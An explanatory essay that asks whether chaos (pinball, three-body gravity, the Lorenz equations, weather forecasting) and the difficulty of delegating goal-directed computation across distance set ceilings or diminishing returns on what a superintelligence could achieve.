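# Two possible limits on superintelligence: chaotic unpredictability and the difficulty of spreading goal-directed computation across space

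## What would it mean for intelligence to hit a ceiling?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent that far outperforms every human at nearly all cognitive tasks but is still subject to the laws of physics. On some tasks, extra intelligence might stop helping such an agent, or help it less and less, because of facts about the world that no amount of thinking can change. Much writing about the future of AI instead assumes that a superintelligence could do almost anything physics permits, and that each gain in intelligence would make it better able to get what it wants.

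Two facts might limit a superintelligence. Some physical systems, most famously the weather, amplify tiny errors so quickly that nobody can forecast them in detail for long. And an agent acting in many places at once cannot do all its thinking in one spot, so it has to hand decisions to distant parts, which may coordinate badly or develop goals of their own. Whether either fact would limit a superintelligence in a way that matters depends a good deal on what "intelligence" and "ceiling" mean, and people who debate this often use both words loosely.

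### Intelligence and its neighbours

Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals across many kinds of situations. One agent is more intelligent than another if it tends to achieve its goals more fully when both start from the same position with the same resources.

The condition about resources separates intelligence from power. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, omits that condition and defines intelligence roughly as the ability to rearrange matter and energy "according to one's whims". It concludes that an AI only slightly above the human level might be able to rearrange most of the visible universe. That may be true, but a definition that includes power makes it hard to ask whether more intelligence brings more power. A person can have much of one and little of the other, as a brilliant prisoner or a dull heir to a throne does.

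Skill at a single task is narrower still. A chess program can beat every living player and be useless for anything else. Ceilings apply to individual tasks, so we could infer almost nothing about intelligence in general from a ceiling on one game. A conclusion about intelligence as a whole would require either low ceilings on a great many tasks or a low ceiling on some ability that most other tasks rely on.

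Prediction is the obvious candidate for such an ability, because planning usually involves working out what would follow from each available action. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) also focus on prediction because they expect a superintelligence to have an unusually large advantage in it, larger than in tasks that need dexterity, so a limit there would be more surprising. Still, predicting an outcome is neither necessary nor sufficient for achieving it. An astronomer can time an eclipse to the second but can't change it, while a thermostat can keep a room at twenty degrees without forecasting the weather.

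This gap has already caused one sharp disagreement. *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that because the ball is unpredictable, there is a ceiling on the player's abilities. A commenter called this a non-sequitur because the premises describe an idealised machine with no player in it, and the post never located the ceiling on pinball even for humans. The commenter seems to be right about the logic. Even according to the post, players improve by avoiding the chaos and working on the parts of the game they can predict, so they can score better without forecasting better. An argument from "no agent can predict this" to "no agent can do well at this" needs a further step, and for some tasks there may not be one.

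### Ceilings, headroom and diminishing returns

The ceiling on a task is the best performance that any intelligence could reach. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and that ceiling. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses the term in much the same sense. Heninger and Johnson reason about an agent with arbitrarily large amounts of memory, computation and cognitive ability, constrained only by physical law. They chose an agent stronger than what most people mean by "superintelligence" because any limit on it also applies to every weaker agent.

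Headroom can be small because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or because it is so hard that nobody, however clever, could do it well. AI Impacts illustrates the range with three games.

Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw in tic-tac-toe. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the game, so a superintelligence would have no headroom, or room to do better than such a human. In chess, the best machine has been stronger than the best human since 1997, so the headroom above human play was at least as large as the machines' lead since then. Pinball has little headroom because the ball's path is too hard to predict. Once the ball bounces more than a few times on its way back to the flippers, no player, human or artificial, can plan its path (the calculation behind this comes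 later). This limits how well a player can plan the next shot, but the commenter disputed whether it also limits the final score.

A hard ceiling on performance is different from diminishing returns. Write performance as a function *P* of intelligence *I*. A ceiling means that *P*(*I*) never rises above some fixed value *C*, however large *I* becomes. Diminishing returns means that each further increase in *I* improves performance by less than the one before, which can continue forever without performance reaching a ceiling. For example, the logarithm of *I* rises by the same amount each time *I* is multiplied by ten, so it grows ever more slowly but still passes every bound. Performance could also improve at a steady rate until it reaches *C* and then stop abruptly, with no earlier slowdown to signal the ceiling.

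Forecasting a chaotic system involves both diminishing returns and a ceiling. Heninger and Johnson note that shrinking the initial error lengthens a reliable forecast only logarithmically. If a tenfold improvement in measurement added three days to the forecast, a hundredfold improvement would add six and a thousandfold improvement nine. The forecast reaches its ceiling when the remaining error is one that no instrument can remove, such as the uncertainty that quantum mechanics imposes at the scale of atoms.

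Claims about diminishing returns are less definite than claims about ceilings because they depend on the scale used, while a ceiling remains when the scale changes. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and a performance curve may flatten badly when plotted against computing power but become a straight line when plotted against the number of times computing power has doubled.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* responds to critics who infer that AI will be weak because the computing resources needed to solve larger problems rise steeply. One of its objections is that these critics ignore nonlinear returns to small advantages in intelligence. Suppose one player wins 55% of the points against another. The better player will win a match of 101 points about 84% of the time, and a match of 1,001 points more than 99.9% of the time. A small edge on each decision can nearly decide a long contest, so diminishing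 returns on individual decisions do not guarantee diminishing returns overall.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that short-term goals reward detailed prediction, while long-term goals depend on heuristics, or rules of thumb, so less skill is enough to reach the best possible performance. As evidence, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts amends this argument to say that the skill needed for the best performance may not fall at all, since finding good heuristics and knowing when to use them is itself difficult, but the marginal benefit of more intelligence does fall. If chief executives also need charisma, and there is some trade-off between charisma and intelligence, the Swedish figures would look the same. The data therefore fit diminishing returns to intelligence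 at least as well as they fit the idea that people are already near the best possible performance.

### The intellect that Laplace imagined

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a famous description of an intelligence without any significant ceiling. It would know every force in nature and the situation of everything in it at a single instant, and could analyse it all. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. Laplace thought that human astronomy gave a feeble idea of such an intelligence, and that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from it.

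Few people now defend Laplace's picture as stated, but a weaker version underlies much speculation about superintelligence. If the world is as regular as Laplace supposed, then a sufficiently intelligent agent should be able to exploit that regularity to excel at anything. Heninger and Johnson challenge this inference without disputing determinism. They allow that exact knowledge of the present might well give exact knowledge of the future, but argue that approximate knowledge, which is all a physical agent ever has, does not give even approximate knowledge of the future.

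This behaviour is called chaos. Small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so long forecasts fail. Ganguly (2025) states more generally that an observer with finite precision has only a finite prediction horizon for such a system, even when its laws involve no chance. The prediction horizon is how far ahead a forecast stays better than a guess from long-run averages. Heninger and Johnson put it at about 10 days for the weather.

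Laplace's intellect also has no location. It takes in the whole universe at one instant and never has to act. A real agent has a location, and its signals take time to travel. This delay, called latency, can't be shorter than the distance divided by the speed of light. The minimum is about 67 milliseconds between opposite sides of the Earth, measured along the surface, and several minutes between Earth and Mars even when the planets are close. The agent can't manage distant events that happen faster than a signal can make the round trip.

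An agent can delegate decisions to something at the place where they need to be made. The delegate might be a copy of the agent, a simpler tool-like system or a more capable successor. Delegation creates problems that an undivided mind does not have. Two delegates with the same goal can still get in each other's way if neither knows what the other is doing, and a delegate's goal may change over time, which is known as value drift.

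Feedback control can partly compensate for bad forecasts. A controller repeatedly observes the system and corrects it, as a driver does on a windy road without predicting the gusts. This requires much less foresight than a plan fixed in advance, but the controller must observe and respond quickly enough, so latency matters here too.

### Where the two limits were first put together

The pairing of these two limits comes from an exchange on an internet forum. In *Alignment being impossible might be better than it being really difficult*, Martín Soto argued that a superintelligence might have to solve the alignment problem itself before it could control the physical world in fine detail. The alignment problem is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Ivan Vendrov replied that the post clarified two related reasons to expect "capability ceilings or diminishing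 returns to intelligence". The first was unpredictability from chaos, and the second was the difficulty of distributing goal-driven computation across physical space, which Vendrov said includes human-AI alignment as a special case.

Goal-directed, or goal-driven, computation chooses actions to bring about a particular outcome. The remark about alignment makes sense if people are the ones delegating. A person who sets an AI to work has moved some goal-directed computation from their own head to a machine elsewhere, and must hope that it still serves the original goal. A superintelligence that builds a second system on the far side of the planet is in a similar position. Soto welcomed the formulation.

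The two limits are related because fine control requires detailed knowledge, and an agent must either hold all of it centrally or spread the work over other systems. Soto thought the first option would require implausible amounts of data and computation. With the second, the agent has to keep those systems working toward its goal.

Soto's worry about the central option, offered with a disclaimer about hand-waving, was that simulation would take too much computation, but Vendrov retold it as a worry about chaos. These obstacles are different, because a one-line formula can be chaotic and take almost no computation to run, while a huge system that isn't chaotic may still be too big to simulate. More computers help much more with size than with chaos. Ganguly instead pairs chaos with formal incompleteness, the theorem that no consistent system capable of arithmetic can prove every arithmetical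 truth. Vendrov's pair has the advantage of being about agents that act in the world, where limits on intelligence would matter most.

### Three tests for a proposed limit

A physical law can establish that a limit is real, and so can a proof, provided that it applies to the actual system and not just to a simplified model of it. A long record of human failure is not enough, since people also failed for a long time at things that machines now do easily. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge the difficulty of showing that a proof applies to the actual system. They can show that single neurons and small networks sometimes behave chaotically, but they regard it as at least partly unsolved whether the human brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

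How much a ceiling on intelligence matters depends on how close it is to the human level. If it is far above the best human performance, as the speed of light is far above the speed of any racing car, a superintelligence has plenty of room to outclass us before reaching it. AI Impacts, whose argument relies on chaos throughout, argues that many things people do badly do not seem inherently unpredictable, and that intelligence gives some advantage even where chaos is present. It concludes that the gap between humans and a superintelligence may be smaller than expected without being close to zero.

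An agent can sometimes work around chaotic unpredictability. In pinball, a machine could react faster than a person or hit the ball so that it avoids the most chaotic parts of the board. A casino can't predict a single spin of the roulette wheel, but it still makes money because it only needs to predict the averages. One of Vendrov's later posts opens with a bold claim credited to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." But controlling an unstable process takes sensors and actuators close to it, and something that decides how the actuators should respond to what the sensors detect. An agent that avoids the first limit this way may therefore run into the second, the difficulty of spreading goal-directed computation across space.

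## Why can no intelligence predict a chaotic system for long?

Every forecast starts with a small error in its description of the present. In a chaotic system, that error grows on average by the same factor over each equal interval of time. How long the forecast stays useful therefore depends on how fast the error grows, how small it was at the start and how much error the forecaster can tolerate.

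### The prediction horizon

Let *d* be the error at the start. After a time *t* it has grown to about *d* × exp(*t*/*L*), where *L* is the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. Let *D* be the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. The forecast fails when the growing error reaches *D*, and taking logarithms gives the time at which that happens:

*T* = *L* × ln(*D*/*d*)

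If *D* is as large as the system's ordinary fluctuations, *T* is the prediction horizon. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) gives the same formula with one extra constant.

A more intelligent forecaster may reduce *d* by building better instruments or finding better equations, but the horizon grows only logarithmically as *d* shrinks. Each tenfold reduction in the initial error adds 2.3 Lyapunov times. The Lyapunov time is a property of the system, and a forecaster who only observes the system can't change that time.

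Exponential growth alone does not make a system chaotic, since money earning compound interest grows exponentially and is easy to forecast. Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that a chaotic system must also stay within bounds. Nearby paths separate but cannot leave those bounds, so the gap between them soon becomes as wide as the system's whole range.

### Twelve bounces

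*You can't predict a game of pinball* works through a case simple enough to check by hand. Three disks of radius *R* = 2 cm stand in a triangle with gaps of *s* = 5 cm between them. The ball moves without friction and bounces perfectly, so its speed stays constant.

Suppose the ball could be on either of two parallel paths, a tiny distance *d* apart. The disk is curved, so the two paths meet its surface at slightly different angles. A path that strikes at an angle θ to the surface's perpendicular is aimed *R* sin θ to the side of the disk's centre, so shifting it sideways by *d* changes the angle by *d*/(*R* cos θ). Reflection doubles that difference. Once the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the two paths are at least 2*sd*/(*R* cos θ) apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1, the error has grown by a factor of at least 2*s*/*R*, which is 5.

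After 12 bounces, the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) has become 2.4 cm. One path could now hit the middle of a disk while the other misses it. The table applies the same formula to other starting errors, with the disk's radius as the largest tolerable error.

| Initial error in the ball's position | Bounces before it reaches 2 cm |
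|---|---|
| A tenth of a millimetre | 3 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 6 |
| The width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) | 12 |
| A thousandth of an atom's width (10⁻¹³ m) | 16 |
| The quantum spread of a billiard ball (5 × 10⁻¹⁷ m) | 21 |
| The Planck length (1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m) | 47 |

Measuring the ball's position to within a thousandth of an atom's width, rather than a full atom's width, extends the prediction by about four bounces. The figures overestimate how many bounces can be predicted, because the calculation assumes that errors grow as slowly as possible and ignores any error in the ball's speed.

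### How small can the first error be?

The pinball post puts the smallest possible uncertainty in the ball's position at the width of an atom. It cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, according to which the more precisely an object's position is fixed, the less precise its momentum must be. For an object as heavy as a pinball, the minimum is much smaller than an atom. Albrecht and Phillips (2012) calculated it for a billiard ball in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*. Fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its sideways speed less certain, which in turn makes its position less certain by the next collision. The best compromise for a 160-gram ball travelling one metre at one metre per second leaves an uncertainty of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, some two million times smaller than an atom. If the minimum is roughly the same for a pinball, the limit on prediction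 is about 21 bounces instead of 12, so the post's conclusion barely changes.

Albrecht and Phillips then estimated how many collisions it takes before quantum uncertainty alone determines which object is hit next. For billiard balls the number was 8, since the balls travel far between collisions and each collision multiplies the error by about 70. For bumper cars it was 25. For molecules of air or water it was below one, so the quantum blur in a molecule's path is already comparable in size to the molecule.

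Thermal noise is the random jostling of molecules in anything warm. If Albrecht and Phillips are right about air and water, a forecaster who tried to predict this noise by tracking every molecule would fail almost at once, because the molecules' motion is unpredictable from one collision to the next. Someone who controls the system can reduce the jostling by cooling it. For everyone else, thermal noise is irreducible error, which no extra data, computation or skill will remove.

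They also traced the randomness of a coin toss to the nerves of the person tossing it. Human nerve signals vary in timing by about a millisecond, which they estimate is enough to change the coin's rotation by half a turn. They call this a plausibility argument and admit to leaving things out. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* observed that a robot with a high-speed camera could call a coin while it was in the air. Both claims can be true, because the camera sees the coin only after the noise in the nerves has had its effect, and a coin in flight isn't chaotic.

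Quantum mechanics doesn't help anyone predict where the ball will be, even though its basic equation is linear and nearby quantum states never drift apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Chaos* lists these properties among the reasons why chaos is hard even to define for quantum systems. A quantum description of a ball is a small packet of possible positions. In a chaotic system, the packet is thought to follow the classical path for only a limited period, called the Ehrenfest time, for which the encyclopedia gives an estimate of about 80 seconds. This period also depends on the logarithm of the quantum uncertainty. Afterwards the packet has spread out, and the theory gives only the odds of finding the ball in each place.

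### Three black holes and the solar system

Gravity provides a cleaner test because the equations are well known and there is no friction or air resistance. Two bodies orbiting each other move predictably, but adding a third often makes the motion chaotic.

Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, simulated 1,212 arrangements of three equal masses, all starting at rest. They ran each simulation until one body escaped, then reversed every velocity and ran it back. Newton's laws work equally well forward and backward in time, so the reversed run would return to its starting point unless the calculation had strayed from the true path.

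About half of the runs failed to return at roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. Boekholt and colleagues repeated the failed runs with increasingly accurate arithmetic, down to a tolerance of 10⁻⁷⁰. The share of failures fell very slowly. By their fitted curve, halving it takes about ten more decimal digits of accuracy. They applied the curve to triples of black holes, each a million times as heavy as the Sun and about a parsec (3.3 light years) apart. Up to 5% of such triples would need a starting accuracy finer than the Planck length, the scale at which distance no longer has a clear meaning in known physics. They call these triples fundamentally unpredictable.

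Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2023), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II*, found that rotation makes three-body systems more chaotic. They had expected it to reduce chaos by keeping the bodies further apart, but rotating triples live longer and so have more time to amplify errors. The unpredictable share of triples rose to about 30% for black holes and nearly 50% for dust grains.

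Assuming a measurement error as small as the Planck length is very generous, since nobody has any prospect of measuring a black hole's position that precisely, and physics at that scale is unsettled. Objects outside the system also disturb it by much more than that. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart estimate that a single Sun-like star a thousand parsecs away would shift the black holes' orbits by about 30 metres. A forecaster who left out that star would fail to predict between 49% and 77% of the triples. A superintelligence could include the star in its model, but the same galaxy contains billions of others.

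*On the inherent self-excited macroscopic randomness of chaotic three-body system* (2014) puts the ratio of the Planck length to the width of the Milky Way at about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵⁶. According to the horizon formula, even an agent that somehow measured a galaxy-sized chaotic system to the Planck length could therefore predict it for only 128 Lyapunov times.

Some starting points are not so sensitive. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) maps three-body starting positions and finds regular regions among the chaotic ones at every scale the simulations reached, including scales below the Planck length. Within a regular region, a microscopic change to the starting position doesn't change the outcome. Proving that a system can behave chaotically therefore doesn't prove that it will do so from a particular starting point.

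How much chaos limits prediction in practice depends on the Lyapunov time. The solar system is chaotic too, but its Lyapunov time is about 5 million years. Over a thousand years an error grows by only about 0.02%, which is why astronomers can list eclipses centuries ahead. Boekholt and colleagues say we know the planets' orbits well enough to predict them for a few million years. A thousandfold better measurement would add about 35 million years. As in pinball, the prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision, but hardly any plans extend far enough for this limit to matter.

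### Information and computation

A forecast can fail for lack of information or computing power, and a simulation can separate the effects of the two.

Stochastic Lifestyle's *How chaotic is chaos?* measures how long a computed solution of the Lorenz equations stays close to the true one. These three short equations are the standard example of chaos, with a Lyapunov time of about 1.1 units. The programmer chooses the starting state exactly, so all the error comes from the computation. A common solver at its default settings followed the true path until about time 20. Standard 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 digits, were precise enough to follow it only until about time 35. Reaching time 60 required an accuracy of about 10⁻³² at each step. A batch of 100 runs took 3 seconds at an accuracy of 10⁻¹⁰ and more than 8 minutes at 10⁻³².

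The number of digits needed grows only in proportion to the horizon, even though the permitted error shrinks exponentially. The post concludes instead that going further gets exponentially harder. By the formula, a thousand correct digits would be enough to follow a simulated Lorenz system for about 2,300 Lyapunov times. An agent with enormous computers could probably do that calculation.

It could not do the same for a real object, because the extra digits would have to come from measurement. By Albrecht and Phillips's figures, the position of a billiard ball on a one-metre table has only about 16 meaningful digits, so calculating with a thousand would mean inventing the other 984. For small chaotic systems, then, the available information is the binding limit on how far ahead a superintelligence can predict.

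Ganguly adds a logical limit, arguing that no algorithmic agent can work out its own prediction horizon for every chaotic system. Ganguly only sketches the proof, which relies on the halting problem, the result that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Even if the argument holds, an agent could still estimate its horizon for a particular system, as in the pinball calculation.

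### What stays predictable

After a simulation of the Lorenz equations diverges from the true path, its long-run averages still come out nearly right. The system's states all lie on or near an attractor, which for these equations is shaped like a pair of butterfly wings. The simulation stays on the attractor and visits each part about as often as it should. Stochastic Lifestyle explains this with the shadowing lemma. The computed path is wrong for the chosen starting point, but it lies close to the true path from a slightly different one.

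The three-body simulations show the same thing. Boekholt and colleagues compared how long their triples survived in simulations at the lowest and highest accuracy. Individual lifetimes often disagreed completely, but the two overall distributions were statistically indistinguishable. The least accurate simulation would therefore have been enough to estimate what share of triples break up early.

Coarse-graining takes advantage of this. Nobody can follow the molecules in a tyre through more than a collision or so, but a cheap gauge can measure the pressure, because pressure averages over a huge number of molecules. Heninger and Johnson give the example of turbulent fluids, where energy is divided between large and small swirls in a regular pattern, although the swirls themselves are irregular. They think a superintelligence might well find similar patterns that people have missed. That seems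 right, and finding them may be the main way it could improve on human predictions of chaotic systems.

Statistical predictions can fail too, and Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos in which they do. In non-stationary chaos, the averages themselves change unpredictably over time, so even a long record of past behaviour is an unreliable guide to future averages. In multistable chaos, the system can settle into any of several patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts, and a forecaster who can't tell which one doesn't know which averages to use. Durstewitz and colleagues regard multistability as typical of complicated systems such as brains and climates.

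Heninger and Johnson probably go too far when they say that the statistics can't be predicted reliably in these cases, though they allow that some patterns may survive. Sometimes a slow and visible cause drives the change, as when greenhouse gases build up in the atmosphere or bacteria in a patient's blood. Durstewitz and colleagues describe a small neural network that learned from a simulated nerve cell while it was firing in bursts, and correctly predicted that the cell would switch to steady firing as one of its settings drifted. They also say that such switches are still hard to forecast and that the most general form of the problem is intractable.

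### What machine learning has achieved

Machine learning can forecast standard chaotic systems for much longer than many people expected. Gilpin (2023), in *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems*, tested 24 forecasting methods on 135 simulated systems. The best methods stayed accurate for 14 Lyapunov times on average, and one of them tracked a well-known system for about 22. By comparison, a 1991 forecasting competition aimed for about one Lyapunov time, and about five was typical before large machine-learning models became common. *Model discovery for dynamical systems with complex-valued product units* (2026) cites a forecast of the Lorenz system that lasted more than 30 Lyapunov times.

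All of this is consistent with the horizon formula. Forecasting 14 Lyapunov times ahead requires an initial error of about a millionth of the tolerable one, and 30 Lyapunov times requires about one part in ten trillion. That precision is unrealistic for a thermometer, but a simulation's output has no noise and up to 16 digits, enough for about 37 Lyapunov times. *Model discovery* recovered the exact equations of three chaotic systems in 84% of trials, and it records the forecast's useful life in those trials as infinite. The formula gives the same result when the equations are perfect and the starting point is identical, because the initial error is then zero.

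Stochastic Lifestyle objects that many papers claiming to forecast chaos end their forecasts before the chaos becomes visible. The objection is fair for several of its examples. Stochastic Lifestyle also calls accurate forecasts beyond one Lyapunov time dubious, but its own experiments contradict this, since the default solver followed the Lorenz system for about 18 Lyapunov times.

By the formula, a forecast with an initial error of 1% becomes worthless within 4.6 Lyapunov times, and one with an error of 10% within 2.3. Noise that keeps entering the system can shorten this further. Durstewitz and colleagues simulated the Lorenz system with continuing noise and found that at the 10% level, prediction beyond one Lyapunov time was hopeless. They advise great care with any claim of better predictions on noisy chaotic data.

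Since 2024, much of the work has moved to the harder task of forecasting a system from a short sample of its behaviour, without having trained the model on that system. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025), in *Panda*, used an evolutionary search to generate about 20,000 new chaotic systems from 129 known ones, then trained a model on them. It beat larger general-purpose forecasting models on 9,300 unfamiliar systems. It also made useful forecasts from recordings of a real double pendulum and of crawling worms. Lai and colleagues still call the growth of error inevitable, and their model's forecasts drift towards the average when they extend far enough ahead. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) reports a similar result for Panda on a simulated food chain. The model forecast several cycles accurately, then drifted towards a constant value, and it gave no reliable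 warning of collapse.

Some of these models may be doing something as simple as copying. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, wrote a program that searches the sample for the stretch most like the latest one and copies whatever came next. On the same 135 systems, it beat every large pretrained model they tried. Copying works because a chaotic system often comes close to repeating itself. Near-repeats are rarer when the attractor is more complicated, so copying then needs a far longer record to reach the same accuracy. It also depends on the system's rules staying the same. *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (2024) notes that copying loses effectiveness in non-stationary systems, where the attractor itself is changing, and *Noise Titration* (2026) finds that large pretrained models do worse still when a chaotic system's settings drift or switch.

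Newer methods try to reproduce a chaotic system's long-run behaviour as well as predict its path. Durstewitz and colleagues found that one small model, trained to reproduce the dynamics of chaotic systems, kept the shape of the attractor over long runs, while the larger models it was compared with settled into flat lines or simple cycles. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026), which adapts a large language model to the task, reports improvements in both path and long-run behaviour in tests of up to 10 Lyapunov times.

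Gilpin found that the best models' accuracy had little to do with how chaotic each system was, and took this as a sign that they were limited by data and model size. Better models should therefore keep improving forecasts on clean simulated data for a while. But extending a forecast from 14 Lyapunov times to 28 would require an initial error about 1.2 million times smaller, and for a real system that would take more precise instruments.

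## How far ahead can the weather be predicted?

People have worked harder at forecasting the weather than at forecasting any other chaotic system, so weather is the best-studied test of a claimed limit on prediction. The usual estimate of that limit is two weeks. Forecasts of large weather systems outside the tropics are now useful for about 10 days, so if the estimate is right, a superintelligence could extend them by only a few days.

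### Why smaller errors may not help

The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz published the Lorenz equations in 1963. A forecaster can predict the system these equations describe arbitrarily far ahead by making the initial error small enough. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that the atmosphere might be much harder to predict. Within a fixed time, two almost identical states of the atmosphere would become as different as two states picked at random, however small the initial difference.

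The argument depends on the atmosphere having motions of many sizes. A storm system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, and each cloud contains smaller eddies. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, recounts Lorenz's reasoning. Errors in the position of a storm system double about every three days, errors in a single cloud double faster, and errors in the eddies faster still. Motions of different sizes affect one another, so even if a forecaster starts with perfect knowledge of the storm system, errors in the eddies will soon cause errors in the clouds and then in the storm system.

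Palmer illustrates this with a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts storms seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes removes the largest errors they cause. If the remaining errors grow twice as fast, this adds only 3.5 days to the forecast. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on. Even infinitely many halvings would not extend the forecast past 14 days.

How quickly the added time shrinks depends on how the atmosphere's energy is divided between large and small motions. Suppose the energy at wavenumber *k* (the number of waves that fit in a given distance) is proportional to *k*⁻ᵖ. Eddies of that size then turn over in a time proportional to *k* raised to the power (*p* − 3)/2, which is roughly how long an error takes to spread to eddies twice as large. In ordinary three-dimensional turbulence *p* is 5/3, so each halving of the eddy size multiplies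 this time by about 0.63. The total time for an error to climb from the tiniest eddies to the largest is

1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … ≈ 2.7

times the turnover time of the largest. An earlier paper by Palmer, *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*, uses this series to show that the horizon is finite. If *p* is 3 or more, small eddies are no faster than large ones, the sum has no limit, and better measurements keep extending the forecast.

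*Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) reaches a similar result by tracking the size of the error instead of the size of the eddies. In simplified models of turbulence, an error of size *d* grows at a rate of about *c*/*d*², where *c* is a constant, so smaller errors grow faster. The time it takes to reach the largest tolerable error *D* is then

*T* = (*D*² − *d*²)/(2*c*)

In ordinary chaos, each tenfold reduction in *d* adds the same amount of time to the forecast. Here, once *d* is a tenth of *D*, removing the error completely would lengthen it by only 1%.

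This limit does not strictly apply to a real fluid at very small scales, where viscosity smooths out the flow and errors grow exponentially again. Someone who had measured every eddy down to a few millimetres could therefore keep extending the forecast, but each further tenfold gain in precision would probably add only seconds. The flap of a butterfly's wings is a disturbance on this scale. In the simulations, disturbances that small faded before they began to grow.

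When Palmer wrote in 2024, nobody had proved that the real equations of fluid motion behave this way, and Lorenz's model has well-known faults. The main objection, given in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (2008), is that Lorenz used equations for a two-dimensional fluid but stressed results for an energy distribution typical of three-dimensional turbulence. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) found that in a two-dimensional fluid, interactions between many scales can make the largest motions more predictable. The atmosphere is close to two-dimensional at the scale of continents but not at the scale of thunderstorms, so this result probably doesn't make long forecasts possible. Later work supports the idea behind Lorenz's model better than the model itself. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) concludes from atmospheric simulations and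 operational forecasts that the effect probably exists for errors that are small enough in both magnitude and spatial extent.

### Where two weeks came from

The two-week estimate is three years older than Lorenz's argument and was based on ordinary exponential growth of errors. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (2024) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues on whether to build a global weather-observing system. Small errors doubled about every five days in the most realistic computer model they had, and from this they extrapolated a limit of about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer.

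With a five-day doubling time, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. The estimate therefore depended on the expected size of the errors in weather observations, and better observations would have extended it. Other runs in the same report lost all predictability in the Northern Hemisphere after 19 to 29 days, depending on the shape of the initial error. *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR* describes similar runs from that period, in which errors stopped growing after about three weeks. Akio Arakawa, who helped build the model with the five-day doubling time, later saw no reason for the limit to be a fixed number.

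Lorenz gave a reason why better observations might not help, and his estimates were also rough. With the constants he chose in 1969, a forecaster could predict clouds for about an hour, storm systems for a few days and the largest motions for a few weeks. In another work from that time he suggested "perhaps three weeks", but said he was reluctant to name a maximum without a safety factor.

Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, combined the two kinds of error growth. Errors at the smallest scales would reach full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so they would cause errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind at larger scales, even if the forecaster had measured those scales perfectly. These errors would then double every three days. If nothing slowed this growth, the temperature error would reach 16 degrees after another 12 days, and the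 forecast would be no better than a guess. Lorenz concluded that the limit was "a few weeks".

### How much headroom is left

In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (1982), Lorenz compared 100 days of forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) with one another and with the weather that followed. He concluded that ten-day forecasts could probably become as good as seven-day forecasts were then.

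Meteorologists usually judge a large-scale forecast by how closely its predicted departures from the seasonal average, about five and a half kilometres up, correlate with the real ones. They count the forecast as useful while the correlation is at least 0.6. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) report in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that the best forecasts passed this test for about 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier.

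Zhang and colleagues then tested how much further ahead they could forecast from a nearly perfect starting state. They ran ECMWF's model, which had a grid spacing of about 9 kilometres, for 20 days from six dates in the winter of 2015 and the summer of 2016. For each date they used ten slightly different starting states, first with differences as large as the real uncertainty and then a tenth as large. Because the same model produced every run, errors in its physics did not affect the spread between runs. The smaller differences extended the useful range by up to 5 days.

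One of the winter runs shows how completely a forecast can fail after that. ECMWF's 15-day forecast missed a severe cold spell in northern Europe in January 2016. A second forecast, which began from a state that differed by a tenth of the usual uncertainty, predicted slightly warm weather over northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures were actually near or above normal.

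The error growth that Lorenz described in 1969 has little effect on today's forecasts because their starting errors are still too large. Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, found that errors spreading from clouds to larger scales set the final limit, but that on average this process is unimportant at the present level of uncertainty. Durran and Gingrich (2014) had already suggested that errors in the large-scale pattern often limit regional forecasts. For now, each halving of the error in the large-scale pattern still adds a roughly fixed amount of time to the forecast. Craig and Selz, in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, put the limit about one week beyond current forecasts. They see the most room for improvement in data assimilation, which combines new observations with a model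 to estimate the current state of the atmosphere.

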